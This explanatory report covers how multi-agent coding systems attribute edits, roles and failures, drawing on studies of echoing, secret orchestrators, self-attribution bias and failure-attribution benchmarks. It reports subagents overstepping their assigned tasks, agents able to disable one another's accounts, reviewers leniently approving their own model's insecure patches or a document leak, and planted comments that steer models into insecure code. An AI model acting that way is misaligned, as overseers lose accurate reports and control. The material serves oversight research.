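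To measure how much the agents worked in one another's files, Anthropic defined "code sharing" for an agent and a file as the proportion of that file written by other agents. An agent's average gives more weight to the files in which it wrote a larger proportion of the code. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score

(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

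A score of zero means an agent's files contain no code written by other agents. A score near one means the agent mostly made small additions to other agents' files.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked in the same files but merged few of their pull requests (proposals to add a change to the main version). In the runs with 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and left most of them open. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes but largely avoided one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with fairly high code sharing.

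Attribution is easier when agents work in separate files, because each agent can usually assume that any change in its files is its own. This assumption fails when another agent edits one of them. Anthropic measured who wrote the code but did not report whether the agents had this information.

Agents also copy code from one another. *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) points out that the agent that runs a piece of code, the agent that passed it on and the agent that introduced it can all be different. If the code does damage, "who did this?" may have three correct answers, depending on which action the question is about.

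### Edits in the wrong directory

An agent can also be wrong about which file it changed. Commands often identify files relative to the current working directory, so a request to edit `settings.yaml` changes a different file if the harness runs it in a different directory from the one the agent expects.

Aident AI's *Claude Code Subagents Sharing a Worktree?*, a blog post by a company that sells tools for agents, summarises several user reports of subagents interfering with other agents' workspaces. In the most recent report, on Claude Code version 2.1.223, parallel subagents that were each supposed to be working in their own copy of the repository changed one another's working directory four times over two rounds of delegation. In older reports, a subagent's edits or git commands took effect in the parent's copy. Aident AI cautions that the reports don't establish a cause or show that every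 parallel session is unsafe.

Other products have had similar faults. In the forum thread *Multi-agent copy from worktree*, Cursor's support staff confirmed that an agent sometimes switches to the main repository and can bypass the step where the user approves commands. In a *Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity complained that its agent ran commands in the directories of unrelated projects.

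If this happened to B, its context would correctly show that it had edited `settings.yaml`, but B would mistakenly believe it had changed only its own copy. If the orchestrator asked B whether it had changed the orchestrator's file, B would honestly say no.

### Worktrees, locks and separate accounts

The copies in these reports are git worktrees. According to Anthropic, each has its own files and branch but shares the main copy's history and link to the remote repository. If B had worked in one, its change to the timeout would have stayed on B's branch until someone merged it. A's git command would also not have affected the orchestrator's uncommitted edit. As long as each agent stays in its own worktree and the user doesn't edit there, any uncommitted change in a worktree comes from the agent assigned to it.

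Worktrees don't separate anything outside the repository. The two subagents that replaced each other's temporary folder would have collided even in separate worktrees, and so would agents that use the same database or running service. Conflicts within the repository can also reappear when someone merges the branches. According to course slides from UT Austin, dividing work badly multiplies merge conflicts. Git still shows an author for each commit after a merge, but it takes the name from a configuration file, so agents with the same configuration appear under one name. OpenAI recommends starting with parallel agents for work that is mostly reading, and being more careful when several will write code at once.

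A lock reserves a file for one agent. If agent A holds the lock on `settings.yaml` and the software enforces it for everyone, any change made during that time must be A's. *AgentRoom* (2026) tested a related arrangement in which agents could claim files, announce their progress and check what the others were doing, in a workspace that automatically merged simultaneous edits. The claims and announcements accounted for the measured improvement. With automatic merging alone, the agents had identical files but no shared "intent". Several agents with no coordination did worse than one. The evidence is modest because the quality scores came mostly from a language model acting as judge.

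Agents may ignore a rule about who can edit what unless software enforces it. Du and colleagues had agents develop rules for shared work, many of them about reviewing and merging changes, and then gave those rules to new agents on a different project. The new agents' code was correct in 25.4% of cases without the rules, 34.6% when the agents could read the rules, and 41.2% when software also applied them. But an agent's lock on a file won't stop a user from changing it in an ordinary editor unless the editor enforces the lock.

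Giving each agent a separate operating-system account is the closest equivalent to a role tag for side effects, because the system records which account owns each file and running program. An agent can also check which account it is using, and compaction doesn't affect the result. However, a file's owner is usually the account that created it, which may not be the one that last edited it, so identifying the last editor also requires a log of changes.

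Accounts also work only if the agents can't override them. The agents in Anthropic's migration experiment had separate accounts, but they also had administrator rights on the shared machine, so they could disable one another's accounts and disguise who was running what. Even when agents lack those rights, an account identifies a single run only if the harness doesn't reuse it. If B stops and a new agent takes over B's account, the new agent will see B's files listed as its own.

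## Mistakes about one's role in the hierarchy

An agent can use a name or an account to identify its own files and messages, but not to work out what it should be doing. B may correctly identify itself as `/root/b` and recognize all its own edits, and still start on work that nobody gave it.

An agent's role in a hierarchy has three parts: its task, its authority, and whom it reports to. The task is what the agent should get done, and its authority is what it may do or approve along the way. Whoever it reports to receives its results and can change its instructions. In the invented repository, the roles might be:

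| Agent | Task | Authority | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Speed up the service and get its tests passing | Divide the work and do whatever the user has permitted | The user |
| A | Add a cache | Edit the code that the cache needs | The orchestrator |
| B | Fix the failing tests | Edit the tests and the code they cover | The orchestrator |

An agent can be wrong about any one of these and right about the others. If B finishes the tests and starts improving the cache, which is A's task, B may know whom it works for and have permission to edit those files, but it is wrong about which task is its own. If B's report ends with "this is ready to deploy" and the orchestrator deploys the service as though the user had approved, the orchestrator is wrong about its authority. Unlike the invented approvals described earlier, B's message is real, but B can't approve anything on the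 user's behalf.

B can also easily mistake the orchestrator for the user, because the orchestrator's request appears in B's context where a person's first message would ordinarily be. B might then write a polished summary for a customer and leave out the failed attempts that the orchestrator needs to know about. It might also take the orchestrator's "yes, delete the old test data" as consent from the data's owner, and so be wrong about what it is authorized to do.

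### Subagents that carried out the whole plan

A thread on Cursor's forum, *Web triggered agents spawning incorrect subagents*, describes subagents that mistook their tasks. A user had divided the execution of a plan into phases, each with its own subagent. One subagent only had to report whether the plan was ready to start, and another only to tidy up the git branches at the end, but both sometimes tried to carry out the plan itself.

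Cursor's staff first replied that the right subagents had started with the right instructions, but that the model, Composer 2.5, had gone beyond them. They advised the user to put the prohibitions at the top of the instructions and list the only commands each subagent was allowed to run. After the user tightened the instructions, the problem continued only in the first and last subagents of a run. The user suspected that these two had never received their instruction files, and the staff began checking the server logs.

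The two explanations imply different mistakes. If a subagent had its instructions, it knew its task and overstepped it. But the orchestrator's message to the first subagent contained only the location of the plan, so without the instruction file, that subagent could reasonably conclude that its job was to carry out the plan.

The user's set-up also shows that agents need separate rules about who has authority to act. The environment's general rules encouraged every agent to commit its changes when it finished, so the user had to state that only one subagent could commit.

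An agent that takes another agent's name may get its whole role wrong. *Two bots, one confused server* describes what happened when Molina Soler added a bot called Nimbus to a Discord server that already had a bot called m900. When Molina Soler asked both bots to introduce themselves, Nimbus twice said that it was m900. When asked why it hadn't responded earlier, Nimbus wrote a guide to checking Nimbus's settings, as if Nimbus were another program. According to the post, Nimbus had no firm statement of its identity and took one from m900's messages, whereas m900 reads files about its own identity at the start of every session. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one conversation, and m900 wrote the post.

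### Echoing

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents abandon their assigned identity and mirror the agent they are talking to. This failure, called echoing, occurs when the language or decisions in an agent's message fit its partner's identity instead of its own.

In most of the conversations, a customer's agent dealt with a seller's agent to book a hotel room, buy a car or arrange industrial supplies. Each agent had private goals and tools, and saw only the other's messages. The researchers paired each of 22 versions of the customer (different models, or the same model with different amounts of reasoning) with each of three versions of the seller, for a total of 66 configurations. They ran more than 2,500 conversations in all, including some in a fourth domain, medical consultations.

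In one conversation, the hotel's agent confirmed a booking for a Mr Smith. The customer's agent then confirmed it too and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" In another, a dealer offered a car for $35,500 and a backup camera for $500 more. The customer's agent replied, as if it were the dealer, that it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000, and the dealer accepted.

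Average rates in the three commercial domains ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model.

| Model acting for the customer | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the domain |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supplies |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the domain |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the domain |

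Reasoning before answering helped little. Models that reasoned echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models that didn't, and more reasoning made no difference. Explicit instructions also had limited effect. Telling the customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's business success barely changed how often Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed.

The models' written reasoning suggests why, since it rarely included any check on the agent's own role. After the hotel confirmed a booking, one customer's agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that it should wrap up politely and that "the user wouldn't care about my utility score anyway". Only the hotel's agent would read that reply, so the customer's agent had apparently mistaken the hotel's agent for a user it was serving. A subagent makes the same mistake when it takes its orchestrator for the user.

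Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because it mostly puts models in the position of a business serving a customer. Agents acting for customers did echo more than agents acting for sellers, but the study tested many more models as customers, so the comparison is uneven.

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. The researchers suggest that an agent may lose track of its instructions as the context grows. But conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so it usually began near the end, when someone has to confirm the deal. The seller normally does that, and a customer's agent may start echoing because the conversation has reached that stage rather than because it has grown long.

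### How the researchers judged echoing

The researchers used GPT-4o to check each completed conversation for echoing and to identify which agent echoed and in which message. They excluded the 7% of conversations that ended without a deal, so the rates don't show whether echoing makes a deal less likely.

Human reviewers of 150 conversations agreed with GPT-4o 91.1% of the time. They rejected about 13% of its positive verdicts, so some of the echoing in models with very low rates may be false alarms. Rates also varied by judge. On one sample, GPT-4o flagged echoing in 28% of conversations, Claude Haiku in 41% and GPT-4.1 in 46%. The large differences between the tested models are therefore more reliable than any single rate.

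### Stating the role in every reply

The most effective remedy was a fixed reply format that required each agent to briefly describe its role in one field and then write its message in another. The software passed only the message to the other agent. With this format, GPT and Claude Sonnet 4 models echoed in 9% of conversations. This rate can't be compared with the 70% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the researchers couldn't test the Gemini models with this format.

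Another remedy made the problem worse. Every few turns, the software added a reminder of the agent's identity to the end of the agent's own last message. Agents sometimes copied the reminder into their next reply while still speaking as the hotel. The successful format may work better because the model writes its own role immediately before the message.

Echoing could be rarer in a hierarchy than in these conversations, where the two agents had competing interests and neither could give the other orders. An orchestrator directs its subagents and shares a goal with them. A subagent also often receives one prompt and returns one report, so it may never reach a seventh turn of conversation.

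The medical consultations are somewhat closer to a hierarchy, since a doctor has authority that a patient lacks. Echoing was less common there, appearing only in GPT-5 (2%), the Gemini 2.5 models (15–18%) and Llama 3.1 8B (30%). The researchers suggest that the clear difference in authority protects against echoing, but the doctor and patient also had no competing interests, so the cause is uncertain. Agents in an orchestrated system are often copies of one model, and the orchestrator may repeatedly send a subagent more work. The study didn't test those conditions, and many current models are newer than the ones it used.

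### An orchestrator the workers did not know about

The agents in the echoing study had correct information about their roles and lost hold of it. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, gave some agents a false picture of the hierarchy from the start. The experiment had 365 runs, each with five agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared three arrangements:

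- One agent led the team openly.
- The same agent coordinated the team in secret. Its summaries reached the workers as notices that team policy had been updated, and the workers' prompts described them as equal team members.
- All five agents were equals, with no leader.

In about half the runs, every agent also received a long set of ethical rules.

In 180 of the runs, the agents discussed a coercive scenario. An automated facility that housed them demanded sexual disclosures, and later told them to choose a member to expel into the freezing cold. The agents could speak to the group, whisper to one member or write a private monologue. Fukui scored each group on a "dissociation index":

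dissociation = *z*(share of actions that were monologue) + *z*(protective words) − *z*(sexual words)

Among groups with the ethical rules, the average *z*-score (the number of standard deviations from the average) was 0.65 with a secret orchestrator, −0.34 with an open leader, and −0.08 with no leader. Groups with a secret orchestrator therefore scored about one standard deviation higher than those with an open leader.

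Much of this comes from the orchestrator. It spent 44% of its actions on monologue, compared with 22% for open leaders and 11% for its own workers. Fukui interprets this as a retreat into private thought. But the orchestrator may simply have been following its instructions, since according to its prompt, members could not directly see its statements, so it had little reason to speak to them. If every agent took about the same number of actions, the orchestrator alone accounts for roughly half the difference in monologue between groups with secret and open leaders.

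The workers under a secret orchestrator are a better test because they had the same prompts as the agents in the leaderless groups. Monologue made up 11% of these workers' actions, compared with 6% in those groups. The unexplained policy notices or the fifth member speaking less may have caused the difference.

Researchers normally preregister an experiment by recording their hypotheses before collecting data. Fukui registered this one after collecting the data on the discussions and while still collecting the rest, but before analysing any of it. The comparisons between individual roles, including those for the orchestrator and the workers, were not in the registered plan.

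It is also doubtful that the index measures an internal state. It counts protective words as a symptom, although an agent that refuses to expel someone would naturally use them. A second index, for "collective pathology", counts a lack of them as a symptom. More monologue raises both scores, and any change in protective language raises one of them. Fukui acknowledges that nobody systematically checked whether the keywords match what they are meant to measure. The groups did write differently, but the index can't establish that their agents were dissociated.

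### Why the task results were the same

In the other 185 runs, the teams reviewed a software specification, which contained three planted errors in 125 of the runs. Every team found at least one error, and at least 98% of teams found each error. Scores this high left almost no room for the team's arrangement to make a difference. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse in 26 pilot runs, so a harder task or a weaker model might have revealed a difference.

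The scoring was also lenient because it relied on keywords, and all 60 reviews of an error-free specification contained at least one. Reviews averaged about 21 keywords on ethical concerns when the specification had no planted errors and 29 when it did, so the teams would have discussed privacy and surveillance even without the planted errors.

Fukui concludes that testing only the output would miss the distortion inside such systems. But the discussions and reviews were different tasks in separate runs, so the experiment doesn't show that any one team was disturbed internally while doing flawless work.

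Fukui compares the secret orchestrator to those in Claude Code and Cursor. The resemblance is limited, since a subagent in those products receives an explicit assignment, while Fukui's workers received unsigned notices and weren't told that anyone was coordinating them.

### How far a subagent should trust its orchestrator

A subagent that knows who its orchestrator is still has to decide how far to obey it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers, users and other sources. Each instruction has a level of authority, and the model should prioritize higher levels. OpenAI (2025) tells models, in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, to obey developers and users except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safer answer.

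An orchestrator is neither a developer nor a human user, though it may be passing on what one of them wants. B's prompt could combine the user's request, a developer's rule and the orchestrator's own idea, all in the orchestrator's words. To rank these instructions correctly, B would need to know where each one came from. If the orchestrator writes that the user wants the old timeout back, B usually can't check.

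Anthropic limits how much orchestrators and subagents should trust each other. As described earlier, Claude Code tells an orchestrator that a subagent's report carries no authority from the user. ConductAtlas' *Multi-Agent Trust and Prompt Injection Risk* quotes a sentence that it attributes to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5. According to that sentence, Claude should behave safely and ethically under an orchestrator whatever the source of its instructions, because Claude can't check whether the orchestrator is really another Claude or whether someone has tampered with it. The attribution is uncertain because ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' published terms, calls the model Sonnet 4.5 in its commentary on the same page.

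A rule like this protects against harmful orders, but it doesn't define the limits of a subagent's job. If the orchestrator mistakenly asks B to rewrite the cache, the request is still safe and ethical, so B would have to know A's assignment to recognize the mistake.

Developers can prevent some of these mistakes by limiting what a subagent can do. If Cursor's eligibility checker had been unable to edit files, it could not have carried out the plan, however it interpreted its job. The clean-up subagent is harder to restrict, because it needs to run git commands, and a general command line would also let it edit files. The harness would have to check each command against a list of permitted ones.

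## Leniency towards actions the model takes to be its own

Suppose B gets a failing test to pass by deleting the line that failed. A reviewer should catch this before the change goes live, but in an orchestrated system the reviewer is often the same model, whether it runs as B, the orchestrator, or another subagent. If a model judges work more leniently when the work seems to be its own, a reviewer that is wrong about who made the repair may also misjudge how good the repair is.

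Reviews of this kind are routine. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of review agents that the company runs on nearly every proposed code change. The share of changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. A person still decides whether to approve each change. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that agents asked to design an evaluation system also prefer to appoint their own model as judge.

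### Self-preference and self-attribution bias

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own output over someone else's. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the action is presented as its own than when it isn't. Studies of self-preference compare different texts, so a model may favour its own answer because that answer is better, or because it can't tell which is better. Studies of self-attribution bias keep the action the same and change only how they present it to the model.

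Much of the self-preference in earlier studies seems to come from judges that couldn't tell. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. They measured how often the judge still voted for that answer over a better one, then replaced it with another model's equally unsuccessful answer and measured again:

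self-preference = average of [*P*(vote for own bad answer) − *P*(vote for another model's bad answer)]

On a broad knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of winning, but only 0.3 percentage points of this remained after the baseline was subtracted. For Llama 3.3 70B, the chance was 65.4%, and 23.3 points remained. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the baseline, and about half of the earlier results stayed statistically significant.

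### The same patch in three positions

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the main task, a model wrote a patch for a real software bug and rated its correctness out of ten, and the project's own tests showed whether the patch worked. The researchers compared three conditions:

- Fresh context: a user message in a new conversation presents the patch and asks for a rating.
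- Previous turn: the patch appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Same turn: the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

AUROC measures how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. The model put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order when it saw the patch fresh, and 11 in 100 when it rated the patch as it wrote it. GPT-5's ratings rose mainly for the patches that failed, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch.

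The researchers also planted comments in the code that looked like instructions from its maintainers and led the models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of this research, found that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the researchers forced them to click it.

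The bias was much weaker when the patch was off-policy, meaning that another model or a person had written it. On these patches, Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats. So the format alone doesn't explain the leniency, and a developer who tests a reviewer only on a fixed set of code written by others could overestimate how well it will judge its own code.

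The pattern has exceptions. Some models showed no bias on some tasks, and there were clear shifts in a set of 200 computer-use scenarios even though the researchers had supplied every action. The results for supplied essays are hard to interpret because the paper's text describes mostly leniency, but seven of the ten models fall on the self-critical side of its ranking. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

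The previous-turn condition also shows that the bias depends on apparent ownership. The researchers copied each patch from an earlier run into a new conversation, so by this report's definition the patch was not the rater's own action. Even so, placing text written by the same model where the rater's own text would be was enough to make the ratings more lenient.

Safety researchers worry that a model monitoring a copy of itself might deliberately cover for it. Khullar and colleagues point out that unintentional leniency can have the same result, so a monitor's approval of harmful actions by its own model is not decisive evidence of collusion.

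### Labels and positions

Telling a model "you wrote this" had very little effect on its ratings. When Khullar and colleagues presented insecure patches in a fresh context and varied only the stated author, a model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of ten. Moving the model's own patch into its previous turn changed the ratings far more.

This limits what tests can show when they only tell the model who the author is. Anthropic tests new Claude models by telling them that Claude wrote a transcript and checking whether their ratings improve. According to a summary of the results, *Section 4b*, the shift was under 0.2 points out of ten for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and larger for Haiku 4.5. A small shift on this test doesn't show that a model would fairly judge a patch in its own previous turn.

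Labels can still have some effect, particularly on matters of taste. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rated one another's choices on a seven-point scale. The models wrote no stories, so judges couldn't recognise anyone's prose. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion to two adjacent scores. But labelling a set "your own selection" rather than attributing it to "another language model" raised its rating by an average of 0.43 points, whichever model had chosen it.

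This conflicts less with the first study than it seems to, because both effects are modest. A seven-point scale spans six points, so 0.43 is about 7% of the range, while half a point on a scale from zero to ten is 5%. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only about 0.2 on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered feasibility ratings.

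Position has a large effect in another experiment, by Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, and then let the model continue. The measure was

blind spot = 1 − *P*(right answer | error in model's reply) / *P*(right answer | error in user's message)

The models' blind spot for their own errors averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without special training in reasoning. At that rate, a model that corrected 80% of errors in the user's message would correct about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models usually had the knowledge to correct the error.

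Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which rarely show a writer stopping to correct a mistake. This can't fully explain self-attribution bias, because the models that showed that bias were asked for a rating and didn't have to interrupt themselves. Tsui's test also can't show whether the blind spot depends on whose turn contains the error or on whether that turn has ended.

### What an orchestrator sees

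These experiments don't settle whether an orchestrator would be lenient towards its subagents. B's work appears outside the orchestrator's own turns, as a tool result or a notification, but the same conversation also contains the orchestrator's plan. The table compares this case with other reviews in the invented repository.

| Reviewer | Where the edit appears | Closest condition in the study |
|---|---|---|
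| B, checking its own repair | B's earlier tool calls | Previous turn |
| A Claude Code fork of the orchestrator, checking the timeout edit | Tool calls copied from the orchestrator | Previous turn |
| The orchestrator, checking B's repair | B's report and the repaired files | None |
| A fresh subagent, checking B's repair | Its prompt or the repaired files | Fresh context |

A fork can review an edit without being briefed, but it would probably share the orchestrator's leniency towards that edit, even though the fork didn't make it.

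The evidence is mixed on whether the orchestrator itself would be lenient towards B's repair. In the fresh-context condition, models rated patches by their own model accurately, which suggests that shared authorship alone doesn't cause the bias. However, the orchestrator's earlier turns contain the instructions it wrote for B. If those instructions led to a poor repair, the orchestrator would have to find fault with its own plan to notice. B's familiar style could also make its report seem more like the orchestrator's own words, as the role probes suggested. Khullar and colleagues note that they didn't study long agent sessions or the effects of compaction.

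The orchestrator could also trust B too much because B is a different agent. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a model each answer a question, see one other copy's answer, and answer again. When the two answers differed, most models adopted the other copy's answer more often than they kept their own. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on one test, the difference between these two rates was 0.608. It fell to 0.024 when the researchers removed the labels showing which answer was the agent's own.

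The same model can show both tendencies. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models became more confident in an answer when they could see they had given it earlier, but gave too much weight to advice against it. An orchestrator might therefore be too confident in its own plan until B objects, and then give it up too easily.

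### Copies that share a mistake

Starting a fresh subagent to review B's repair removes the misleading position, but the reviewer still has the same weights and may make the same mistake. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with six small models that answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh context, without being told which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as for other models' errors. At these ratios, a model that accepted 60% of other models' errors would accept roughly 78% to 93% of its own.

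A model may be lenient towards its own errors without recognizing that it made them. Its own errors are all on questions it got wrong, but it might have correctly answered some of the questions other models failed. When the researchers hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time. Hiding B's name from a reviewer would not help with errors of this kind.

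A different model is often better at checking a model's answers than the model itself. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 openly available models on tasks with known answers. They defined a verifier's gain as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the answers its verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Models gained least from verifying their own answers and most from a verifier in another model family. Models that were better at solving problems tended to accept more wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family.

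Lu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because some models already check their work as they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family, so the same model had often already missed the remaining errors in one check.

The benefit of a fresh context is also less certain in ordinary reviews. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts generated by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model look for them. The scores below combine the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real.

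| Review | Score |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, with only the work | 28.6% |
| Same session that produced the work | 27.1% |
| Fresh subagent, with the work and the original request | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly outperformed only the second review in the same session. Song had reported a wider advantage, but withdrew that claim after finding that the results varied between runs and that the records of one run couldn't be verified. The test may also understate the value of a fresh context, because the model was looking for planted errors, and self-attribution bias is weakest for mistakes the model didn't make.

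### Making the reviewer harder to please

In a March 2026 post for Anthropic, an engineer describes building applications with one agent that wrote code and another that evaluated it. Agents confidently praised their own work even when it was mediocre. The separate evaluator was also too generous at first. It found real problems, persuaded itself that they didn't matter, and approved the work. But making the evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the first agent critical of its own work. The engineer made the evaluator stricter over several rounds by reading its logs and rewriting its instructions wherever its judgement seemed wrong. The evaluator also clicked through the running application instead of judging from the code alone.

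A narrow test can be more useful than a second general opinion. Jin and colleagues had a model identify the smallest visible difference between a proposed answer and a rival, then had a fresh copy of the model look for only that difference. This check overturned 23.9% of wrongly accepted answers and 12.1% of correctly accepted ones. In B's case, a reviewer could put the original bug back and run the repaired test. If the test still passes, B has stopped it from detecting the bug, and the reviewer can establish this without knowing who wrote the repair.

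## Finding which agent caused a failure and which earned a success

Knowing which agent took an action doesn't establish whether the action affected the outcome. Suppose the web service crashes on the day of its release. The harness's records show that B put the timeout back to 30 seconds, so the edit is B's own. But if A's cache would have crashed the service at any timeout, B's edit didn't cause the crash. An agent can also cause a failure without touching a file. For example, the orchestrator could give B an instruction that could only lead to a bad edit.

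The harness can record authorship, but causation depends on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, which no log records.

Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step responsible for a failed task. Many methods look for the step and then take the agent's name from the trace, the step-by-step record of what the agents wrote and did. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), for example, chooses the step most likely to be decisive and attributes the failure to whichever agent the trace records as its actor. A method like this can find the right step and still identify the wrong agent if the trace has the wrong name on that step.

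### Two definitions of the responsible step

Suppose the orchestrator asks B to check A's cache before the release. At step 3, A writes a cache that stores invoices by date but leaves out the customer's number, so customers can receive one another's invoices. At step 6, B reviews the cache and approves it, which triggers an automatic release. The service then emails hundreds of invoices to the wrong people, and the emails can't be recalled.

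Which step was responsible depends on the definition. Let τ be the trace, and let *Y* be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use a correction rule, which picks the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

*t*(correction) = min { *t* : *Y*(τ with step *t* corrected) = 1 }

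Everything before step *t* stays as it was, and the agents carry on from the corrected step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a no-return rule instead, which picks the earliest step after which no continuation succeeds:

*t*(no return) = min { *t* : *Y*(the first *t* steps of τ, then *c*) = 0 for every possible continuation *c* }

| Step | Would correcting it have saved the task? | Could the task still succeed afterwards? |
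|---|---|---|
| 3: A writes the faulty cache | Yes | Yes, if B catches the fault |
| 6: B approves the cache | Yes | No |

The correction rule attributes the failure to A at step 3, while the no-return rule attributes it to B at step 6. Both rules use the same facts about the case, so more evidence wouldn't settle the matter. A developer who wants fewer faulty caches should look at A, while one who wants to know why the review didn't work should look at B.

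Chen and colleagues chose their rule with such cases in mind. In their example, one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier that should catch invented facts misses it. They blame the verifier. But their formula doesn't account for agents' roles. Because a language model's output is partly random, there is nearly always some continuation in which an agent happens to notice the problem, so the formula, taken literally, would often move the blame to the last moment at which any agent could have noticed. The paper's more practical wording moves the blame to a later agent if that agent was explicitly responsible for checking and correcting the mistake. Applying the rule this way requires knowing each agent's role.

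The correction rule breaks down in a different case, when a task contains two unrelated mistakes that are each enough to make it fail. Correcting either one leaves the other in place, so the task still fails and the rule identifies no agent as the cause.

### Asking a model who is to blame

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, let researchers score failure attribution using the correction rule. According to Liao and colleagues, it contains 184 failed traces from two sources. The 58 "hand-crafted" traces come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialised agents. The other 126 come from teams that the program CaptainAgent assembled automatically. Experts compared their judgements over several rounds until they agreed on one agent and one step as the cause of each failure.

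The errors can be small. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. Another agent then misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reaches the final answer. The agent that ran the program did nothing wrong, even though the misread names came from its output.

The original study tested three ways of using a language model as the judge:

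- All at once: the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model goes through the trace in order and stops when it finds the decisive error.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the trace contains the error, then halves that part, and so on.

Liao and colleagues compiled the results below, for judges that didn't know the right answer to the task.

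| Method | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted | Agent, automatic | Step, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| All at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Step by step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Binary search | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |

On the automatically assembled teams, all three methods did worse than chance at finding the step. Chen and colleagues cite similar figures from the original study, 51.1% to 54.3% for finding the agent and 12.5% to 13.5% for finding the step.

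Naming the agent that caused a failure is much easier than naming the step, partly because one agent usually takes many of the steps. A judge can pick a harmless step by the orchestrator, miss the orchestrator's earlier bad instruction, and still get credit for naming the right agent. The agent score therefore includes some right answers reached for the wrong reasons, and a developer who wants to fix the system needs to know which step caused the failure.

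### How far the methods had come by late 2026

A failed trace usually contains many false statements, most of which repeat an earlier one. Liao and colleagues try to separate the source of an error from its later copies. Their method works as follows:

1. It finds the step where the failure becomes visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. It works backwards to find which earlier steps supplied the information used there.
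3. It goes forwards again through those steps, marking where an error enters, passes on, changes or gets corrected.
4. Separately, it looks for loops in which the agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
5. It takes at most two suspects from each search and has a model judge which repair would have saved the task.

The loops turn out to matter. Without that search, accuracy for steps on the automatically assembled teams fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

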